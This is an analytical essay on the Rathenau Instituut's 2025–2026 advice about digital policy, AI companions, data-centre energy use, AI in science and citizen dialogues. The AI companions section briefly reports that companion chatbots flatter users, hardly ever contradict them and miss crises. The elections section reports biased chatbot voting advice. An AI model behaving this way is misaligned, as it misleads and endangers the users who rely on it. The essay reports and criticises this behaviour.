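The second ambition is a safe and healthy digital environment. The coalition was considering a minimum age of 15 for social media and measures against excessive screen time. The institute thinks some such measures are helpful but do not address the cause. Platforms earn money by collecting personal data and showing personalised advertisements, so they design their recommendation algorithms to hold people's attention. European laws have not reduced the trade in data, and the institute expects new rules to fail as long as these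 incentives remain.

The institute proposes moving towards other business models, such as contextual advertising and paid online services. With contextual advertising, someone reading an article about running sees an advertisement for running shoes, which requires no tracking. Either change would need European restrictions on tracking, or a ban. The institute suggests that such restrictions could also help simplify the law, which is plausible, since a ban would be simpler than the present system of consent on every website. The note gives no estimate of what publishers and small advertisers would lose.

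The institute advises caution about the age limit. A ban can conflict with children's rights to information and free expression, and young people from marginalised groups may find support online that they lack elsewhere. Age checks could also force everyone to identify themselves, and many teenagers would get around the checks.

On the Digital Omnibus, the institute accepts that simpler rules may be possible. It objects to simplification that takes away citizens' rights or harms companies' interests, since the digital laws also exist to guarantee fair competition. In its view, the Commission's proposal simplified and delayed existing protections and also weakened them.

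As one example, the institute cites indications that pupils think less critically when they use generative AI, and concludes that the AI Act rightly treats education as a high-risk field. This argument is weak because the high-risk rules for education cover systems that affect someone's school career, such as those that score exams. They would not normally cover a chatbot that a pupil uses for homework, so even on the original timetable they would have done little to protect critical thinking.

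### AI companions

The institute considers AI companions the next problem of this kind. Companies market these chatbots as friends, partners or therapists. Some, known as grief bots, use photos, emails or videos to imitate a dead person. AI companions flatter users and hardly ever contradict them. They also collect intimate data, and the Mozilla Foundation counted an average of 2,600 trackers in the first minute of a chat.

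Existing law fits these products poorly. The AI Act's transparency requirement protects people who might mistake a machine for a human, but users of AI companions know they are talking to a machine and can still become attached to it. It is unclear whether the law can be used against flattery and addictive techniques. Dutch law does not protect privacy after death, which matters for grief bots. Psychologists, doctors and makers of medical software must meet strict requirements that companion and therapy apps can avoid. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that such apps often fail to recognise a crisis.

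The institute therefore wants extra legal protection and stricter requirements for chatbots that simulate relationships. It also asks the cabinet to address loneliness and pressure to perform, which make these products attractive. Participants in its public dialogues went further and wanted mental health apps and grief bots to be tested and available only under professional supervision.

The first of two arguments for these proposals concerns harm to users. The institute admits that research on children's development is still limited, but argues that no commercial provider can show that a grief bot is good for a child. This puts the burden of proof on the seller, which is reasonable for a product aimed at grieving children but harder to defend for adults who know what they are buying.

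The other argument is about human dignity. The dialogue participants believed that a machine can only fake the reciprocity and lived experience that a relationship requires. The institute argues that if companies sell intimacy on a large scale, they damage something people share, even if individual users are content. No study of users' well-being could refute this argument, and someone who does not share its view of relationships has little reason to accept it. In 2023 the institute mentioned that attachment to a machine can have positive aspects, but it says little about them in its 2026 note.

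### Elections

The third ambition is an inclusive and resilient democratic process. Generative AI makes it easier to produce deepfakes, and recommendation algorithms can spread them. More and more voters also ask chatbots for advice, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this advice biased and unreliable.

The institute again looks at platform design. It suggests algorithms that reward messages that build bridges between groups, and giving researchers and journalists more access to how platforms rank content. It also warns the government about its own tone, because alarming messages about disinformation can make people distrust everything they read online, including what is true.

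### The energy demand of AI

The cabinet wanted to speed up building AI infrastructure while 14,000 companies were waiting for a connection to the electricity grid. The institute's fourth chapter starts from this conflict. Digital technology can help, for instance by matching local supply and demand so that existing cables can carry more, but it also uses power. The International Energy Agency expected the world's data centres to more than double their electricity use by 2030, and the institute does not believe more efficient chips will solve the problem.

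Its example is a Microsoft project in Amsterdam. The Netherlands has banned very large data centres, and the city has a moratorium until 2035. Microsoft nevertheless plans three separate 85-metre towers, which together will use as much electricity as all the households of Haarlem.

The institute recommends a single framework for judging every type of data centre by its energy use and its contribution to digital independence. Under this framework, European data centres might get priority. The institute also wants the government to develop scenarios for reducing demand, and a public debate on which uses of AI are worth the energy. The two criteria can conflict, because running more services in Europe may require more data centres in the Netherlands, where the power grid is full. The institute does not say which should then weigh more.

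### Innovation simplism

In the fifth chapter, the institute warns against "innovation simplism" (*innovatiesimplisme*), its term for the assumption that more technology automatically benefits society. It distinguishes four tasks for the government: supporting innovation for the economy, directing innovation towards social problems, fitting new technology into society, and regulating its opportunities and risks. A government that only promotes the adoption of AI neglects the last three.

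In health care, AI can speed up record-keeping, but staff have so much to record because the system requires them to account for every action. If AI makes recording faster, the pressure to simplify the system may disappear. TNO found that the costs and benefits of generative AI in health care often fall on different parties, which helps explain why many projects never get beyond a pilot. The Rathenau Instituut also cites a review which concluded that many studies overestimate the benefits and savings of medical AI.

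The government has invested about 600 million euros in two education programmes for digital innovation and AI. But schools know too little about the quality of digital teaching materials, and primary schools depend heavily on big technology companies. The institute wants to judge technology in both sectors by its effect on public values, such as equal opportunities and the professional autonomy of teachers.

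Its reasoning applies even to an AI system that does its task very well, because such a system can still be the wrong answer to a shortage of teachers.

The sixth ambition applies the same approach to technologies that are still developing. Earbuds may soon contain sensors that measure brain activity, and the institute wants a European strategy for protecting such data. For quantum technology, it asks the government to consider fair access and surveillance as well as the threat to encryption.

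### The case for faster adoption

The other side points to Europe's weak position. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, the former central banker Mario Draghi noted that only four of the world's fifty largest technology companies were European. He argued that Europe had to close its innovation gap with the United States and China, and that its many overlapping digital rules made it harder for young companies to grow.

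The coalition agreement draws on this report. According to the institute, the agreement also follows the national AI plan (AI-deltaplan) in making AI and digitalisation a priority of industrial policy. The coalition wants more organisations to use AI, fewer obstacles in planning, energy and permits, and a simpler GDPR.

The previous cabinet had made the case in more detail in a letter to parliament, arguing that AI would add value in almost every sector and raise productivity (Dutch government, 2025). It hoped for much the same benefits in drug research and health care as the institute had described in 2023. It also wanted to move quickly because it believed that the United States and China were trying to tie other countries to their own approach, and that Europe could offer an alternative only if it had a strong AI industry.

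This argument also bears on digital dependence, because heavy rules could strengthen the large American companies that the institute wants to restrain. Such a company can spread the cost of compliance over hundreds of millions of users, while a Dutch start-up cannot. The objection is convincing for paperwork that every company has to do, but less so for rules that bind only the largest platforms. The AI omnibus partly addresses this problem by extending the relief for small businesses to companies with up to 750 employees.

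Some critics think the EU has conceded far too little. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus only postponed these requirements until December 2027.

The ministers and the institute agree on more than their tone suggests. The ministers wanted to simplify European rules without sacrificing their purpose, a condition close to the institute's own. Both want to reduce digital dependence and see government purchasing as a way to do it. The coalition also plans to ban addictive and polarising algorithms, which targets the design of platforms.

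The coalition and the institute disagree about AI adoption. The coalition treats wider use of AI as a goal in itself, because it expects growth and better services to follow. The institute wants proof of a social benefit first. It also regards energy as a limit on AI use, while the coalition regards it as an obstacle to remove. The evidence on pilots and overestimated savings supports the institute's caution. But in its note, the institute gives much more attention to the harm from adopting AI too early than to the harm from adopting it too late, such as delays in patient care.

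### Advice for a single debate, and its effects

On 20 August 2026 the Rathenau Instituut published *Herziening van de Wiv 2017*, a message to parliament for a committee debate on the intelligence services two weeks later. The revision of the 2017 law on these services had long been off the agenda, although threats and technology were changing quickly. The institute asked politicians to set limits on the use of new data sources and technology, to keep checks and balances when they simplify the rules, and to hold the services to their legal tasks. With the second request, it repeated its position on the Digital Omnibus.

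The institute's clearest influence on government policy came from advice older than either document. In March 2025 the government told parliament that digitalisation in education is responsible only if it takes public values into account. According to the institute, the government took this approach from a 2023 report by the research firm Dialogic, which had relied on the institute's 2022 study. The advice influenced how ministers describe the problem, but the institute still found their policy too dependent on schools solving it themselves.

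It is unclear whether the 2026 note has changed any motion, government reply or law. The Council's decision to keep the definition of personal data matches the institute's advice, but it is weak evidence of influence, because member states had opposed changing it since February 2026 and the EU's data protection authorities supported them.

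## Dialogues with citizens and scientists about AI, 2025 and 2026

The institute's advice on AI companions drew on conversations with citizens, and Cuppen wrote the foreword to the report on those conversations. The foreword is one of three texts on technology and democracy that she delivered or signed as director. The three texts contain little about AI itself and nothing about AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or the risk of human extinction.

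### What Cuppen has said as director

*Waardevolle meerstemmigheid* ("Valuable polyphony"), a lecture Cuppen gave on 14 November 2024, is the most detailed of the three. She asks how science, technology and innovation can help with social problems while people with different views are still heard. Much of her answer comes from her research on energy conflicts. She adds that organisations that take conflict seriously early on may decide faster, because a conflict they ignore tends to return and be more intense. She gives no example of this happening.

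Cuppen also warns that developers, experts and policymakers largely determine what everyone expects of a technology. Their expectations attract money and staff, which makes some futures more likely and leaves others out. The argument fits AI well, but she does not apply it to AI. In the lecture, she mentions AI only in passing, when she refers to algorithms that disadvantage certain groups and the dependence of public services on a few technology companies.

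Cuppen admits that she sometimes finds it hard not to take sides. People urge the institute to take a position, but she thinks it is often more useful if it doesn't. This helps explain why the institute often leaves the hardest choice to politicians.

In her foreword of June 2026, Cuppen describes a family trip through Japan in the summer of 2025. Translation and navigation apps were a great help, but the most memorable moments came from chance meetings with people. She then reports that participants in the dialogues fear that AI appears to offer social contact but erodes it without people noticing. She believes society as a whole has something to lose here. She suggests that the government, besides promoting and regulating new technology, should help citizens deal with it.

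The third text is the foreword to the 2025 annual report, which she signed with board chair Maria Henneman. They question the idea that innovation will solve social problems and recall the message of Gerhart Rathenau, the institute's namesake, that citizens should have a say in the social consequences of technology.

### How mathematicians and physicists use AI

The institute's project on AI in science ran from June 2025 to October 2026. According to EPTA's *AI and Science*, the project examined how AI changes the nature of scientific knowledge, what quality control this requires, and which skills scientists will need.

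For one case study, researchers interviewed ten mathematicians and physicists at Dutch universities. A group of mathematicians had already warned in June 2026, in the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, that AI was putting the core values of their field under pressure, and stressed that mathematics is about human understanding.

The results appeared on 8 October 2026 in the Rathenau Instituut's *AI in de wetenschap 5*. The interviewees mostly used commercial models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, often with premium subscriptions they had taken out on their own initiative and paid for themselves. They also used models for writing code and mathematical calculations. A few were experimenting with agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. In theoretical physics, agents can refine a research question, generate data, write code and help with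 the article.

The scientists used AI in almost every phase of their work, including to summarise literature, try out a method on a problem and polish their texts. Some also used it to review other people's papers, and in a few cases they trusted it to find mistakes in the logic or the calculations. If authors and reviewers depend on the same few models, both could overlook an error that those models tend to miss.

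The interviewees knew about the risks, and the institute gives several reasons why they used AI anyway. Scientists have to publish and review a lot. AI makes papers easier to produce, so journals receive more of them, and scientists turn to AI to keep up with the extra work. Many theorists also work in small fields where a handful of colleagues around the world are competing to reach the same result first. A chatbot can be a sparring partner for them and possibly give them an advantage over those colleagues.

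The interviews show that a university may have little control over this, because some of its staff pay for their own subscriptions. Ten interviews are too few to show how common any of this is.

### Three desired futures for 2040

The institute found that Dutch discussions of AI in science dealt mostly with current applications and too little with the long term. It therefore used backcasting, which starts from written descriptions of futures that some people want and works back to the decisions needed to reach them. In its introduction to these futures, the Rathenau Instituut (2026) stresses that generative AI can speed up and enrich research but also uses energy, creates technological dependence and involves social exploitation.

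Together with people from the field, the researchers wrote three desired futures for 2040. On 31 March 2026 about 25 experts discussed them at separate tables, one for each future. The Rathenau Instituut's *Verslag dialoogbijeenkomst*, its record of the meeting, lists what they thought would have to change:

| Desired future | Generative AI in 2040 | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating science | Researchers use it intensively and direct a "team" of models | Universities retrain researchers for this role; publishers set up separate communication for people and for models; funders pay for data work instead of persons and projects |
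| Shared science | It helps citizens become equal partners in research | Universities create more varied careers and teach both researchers and citizens about AI; funders set money aside for citizen science |
| Craft science | Researchers use it cautiously, under strict rules | Science slows down; researchers may publish only a maximum number of papers; more money goes to science as a whole |

Some participants wanted to combine the three. They pointed out that people at every table valued transparency, and imagined a digital "research twin", an assistant that would be fast and reliable. Others thought this obscured real differences. Shared science would almost eliminate the distinction between professional and citizen researchers and leave no room for fundamental research as it exists now. Accelerating science requires investment in data and better models, whereas craft science would require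 spending the same money on staff and training. The second group has the better argument about funding, because the same money can't be spent on both.

The experts also disagreed about whether one answer could suit every discipline. A cell biologist handles data very differently from a philosopher of science. But some participants considered reproducibility and reliability universal values, which would limit how much the rules could differ between disciplines.

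The organisers asked about a fourth future, in which science bans generative AI altogether. Most participants rejected it, fearing that Dutch science would end up in an international "vacuum" and miss an opportunity. A few still saw value in working it out for comparison. The lack of support is weak evidence of what scientists in general think, since the institute had invited people who work on the development and use of generative AI in and around science.

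### Why rules for AI are not enough

The final report, *Regie over AI in de wetenschap* ("Control over AI in science"), came out in October 2026. Its main finding was that Dutch experts are deeply divided over the role generative AI should play, as Monterie (2026) reported for Computable in *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap*. They differ on whether science should speed up or slow down, how closely it should work with companies, and whether the Netherlands should invest in digital infrastructure mainly at home or with other European countries. The scenarios for 2040 range from limited use, with a legal ban on irresponsible uses, to a science system with AI at its centre.

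The institute names seven areas that need choices:

- scientific integrity;
- the training of researchers;
- the publication system;
- research funding;
- the way universities recognise and reward their staff;
- relations between science, society and business;
- technological infrastructure.

Only some of these are about AI itself. The institute had earlier called for clear rules to be introduced quickly. According to *Rathenau warns against irresponsible AI use in science*, an article in Delft University's newspaper Delta, it pointed to a sharp rise in fake articles written with AI and warned that incorrect use undermines trust in science. In October it still welcomed guidelines on which uses are acceptable and what requirements the models must meet. But it argued that academic careers, funding and publishing were overburdened and contested before generative AI arrived, and that AI makes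 these problems worse.

The interviews support this argument. A code of conduct can require a physicist to disclose that a chatbot helped to write a paper, but it does not address the pressure to publish that made the chatbot attractive. The limit on publications proposed at the craft science table would address that pressure directly, although a country that introduced it alone might put its own researchers at a disadvantage.

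The experts have described the options, and the institute wants administrators and policymakers to choose between them soon, because otherwise they may lose control over important parts of the science system. That raises the question, left open in Cuppen's early research, of how to reach a decision when a dialogue ends in disagreement.

### The citizen dialogues

The institute's dialogues with citizens cover a broader field. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations asked for the programme, which runs until 2027 and has three themes: social relations, democratic society and the living environment. The researchers visit four provinces for each theme, so they will speak to people in all twelve.

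The Rathenau Instituut published the results for the first theme in *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?* (2026) ("How many pixels are in a hug?"). For its two citizen panels, the institute looked for people with different backgrounds and views of technology and the future. Each panel had 48 people, who met for a day at six tables of eight. The first panel met in Groningen on 2 November 2024 and the second in Rotterdam on 1 February 2025.

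The researchers also held fourteen shorter local sessions for people who are less likely to join a panel. They found these participants through schools, a library, a church community, a community centre and an association of people with mild intellectual disabilities. The institute reports about 130 participants, but its counts by location add up to at least 194, including 133 school pupils.

The conversations had four steps:

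1. **Values.** Participants discuss what matters to them in friendship, love or family life, using a list of values.
2. **Technology.** They look at existing, emerging and fictional technologies. The panels had a small exhibition for this, with film clips, provocative questions, short talks by experts and devices to try out.
3. **Second thoughts.** They return to their values and ask whether the technology supports or threatens them.
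4. **The future.** They discuss which future they want and what government, companies, scientists and citizens should do about it.

The institute starts from values because it hopes to find concerns that are not yet on the political agenda, which it might miss if it began with what the technology can do.

Participants were often positive about technology that connects people. One older woman in Rotterdam regularly stayed on the phone until one in the morning with friends and family in Turkey. A man with a mild intellectual disability met his girlfriend on a dating site for people like him, after users of an ordinary site called him names. Some participants hoped to visit friends as holograms once they could no longer travel. Others preferred less technology, and one woman said digital services made life far too complicated for members of her group who could not read.

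Participants were more critical of technology that people talk to instead of through. They accepted a chatbot therapist only for temporary use and under proven guidelines. They wanted a right to "digital mortality" to apply to grief bots, because they believed privacy does not end at death. Digital friends and partners caused discomfort and indignation. Participants feared that people who get used to contact without friction will forget how to cope with contradiction and setbacks, or how to care for one another.

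The researchers had hoped to collect desired futures, but participants found these hard to describe and mostly imagined futures they did not want. Many worried about the direction of digital technology and felt it was inevitable. Some spoke of losing control over the future. In September 2026, project leader Willemine Willems summed up the dialogues so far with the words "there is a lot of unease and resistance", as Van Trigt (2026) reported in *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst*.

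The institute derived a policy agenda on human dignity from these conversations. Part of it continues existing policy through tighter laws, stronger supervision and responsible design. The institute also wants limits on the sale of intimate relationships, by analogy with biotechnology, where the law does not allow companies to make human material a source of profit. The analogy shows that societies sometimes keep markets out of part of life, but a conversation with a chatbot is not part of anyone's body, so the institute still has to explain why the same rule should apply.

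The programme has since moved on to democracy. In 2025, people from Noord-Holland and Utrecht, and from Friesland and Flevoland, took part in two panels. The questions they discussed included whether a digital judge would be desirable and how people can avoid getting stuck in an online bubble.

The institute's 2026 report *Wikken en weten* ("Weighing and knowing") similarly advises people to respond to misinformation by discussing the concerns behind it instead of issuing alarmed corrections. Researcher Anne-Floor Schölvinck explained in Advalvas' *Pas op, zegt Rathenau* (2026) that a warning also spreads a false claim to people who had not heard it.

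### The dialogues and Cuppen's design steps

Cuppen's three design steps for constructive conflict were to select participants by perspective, let like-minded people set out their view, and then confront the claims. These steps offer a way to judge both projects, although the institute does not make this comparison when describing its methods.

The citizen dialogues partly follow the first step. The local sessions brought in people whom organisers seldom hear, which serves what Cuppen called disparity. But the institute's account of its approach mentions no earlier study of which perspectives exist, such as the one before the biomass dialogue, in which people ranked sixty statements. Without such a study, it is hard to know whether a perspective is missing. The report cites research in which some users preferred a virtual conversation partner to their "real" friends. Cuppen would have sought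 out people with this marginal view, but two panels of 48 may well not include any.

The science project comes closer to the second step, because each table worked out a single desired future. However, the institute had written these futures in advance and divided the experts among them. A participant at the craft science table therefore did not necessarily support craft science, whereas Cuppen wanted disagreement to be authentic. The citizens began with their own values, but their tables mixed people with different views.

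Confrontation was the weakest part of both dialogues. The exhibition gave citizens specific products to argue about, much as the biomass workshops had used specific fuels, but the institute asked them to explore tensions between values, which invites reflection more than it challenges anyone's claims. At the science meeting, participants discussed whether AI really is so disruptive. They left that question unanswered and agreed instead that critical thinking about new technology is important, which hardly anyone would dispute.

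Both projects follow Cuppen's advice not to require consensus. The institute presents the division among experts as a finding, and in the citizen report it describes the range of views without counting how many people held each.

### Size, influence and speed

The small numbers matter less for this purpose than for a poll, because forty-eight people can reveal an argument that policymakers had overlooked. But they cannot show how much of the population shares it, and people who spend a Saturday discussing the digital future may care more about the subject than most. About two thirds of the people on the list of local sessions were pupils, who did not choose to come in the same way but are far younger than the average citizen.

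The set-up may also have influenced the answers. Participants saw provocative statements and heard experts discuss ethical questions before they returned to their values. This is a reasonable way to inform people, but it may have made them more uneasy. A control group, as in Cuppen's biomass study, would show how much of the unease people already felt beforehand.

The dialogues are more closely linked to decisions than Cuppen's early workshops were, since a ministry asked for the citizen dialogues and the institute passes the results on to ministries and parliament. In the annual report, the board of the Rathenau Instituut gives two examples of dialogues that had an effect. The institute's work on radioactive waste contributed to a new research policy, and members of parliament often used its contributions on embryos in debates. These are the board's own judgements, and neither example concerns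 AI. The first report from the digital dialogues is too recent to have had much effect.

Speed is the more serious objection. Nineteen months passed between the first citizen panel and the report on it. The *Initiatiefnota*, a policy proposal to the Dutch parliament, says that AI develops orders of magnitude faster than democratic control, legislation and institutions can follow. In *What if AI turns out to be really good at science?*, a column for the University of Amsterdam's newspaper Folia, psychologist Han van der Maas gives an example from his own work. He asked Claude for a computer simulation to test an explanation of a pattern in reading data, and Claude suggested that a mathematical approach might also be possible. He ended up with a paper he has not submitted, because he no longer knows who the author is.

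At the meeting in March 2026, some experts believed that generative AI had already reached a ceiling. They turned out to be wrong that November, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute had published its interviews with mathematicians about six weeks earlier.

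The accelerating future is also partly out of date. It describes researchers directing a team of AI models in 2040, but some of the physicists the institute interviewed were already trying this in 2026. Universities and funders therefore have much less time than the date suggests to decide who counts as an author and who answers for mistakes.

The citizens' conclusions should last longer, because they depend less on what AI can do. Someone who believes that friendship requires two people who can both be hurt has no reason to give up that belief when chatbots become more convincing. But the question becomes more urgent, because more people will be tempted to settle for a chatbot.
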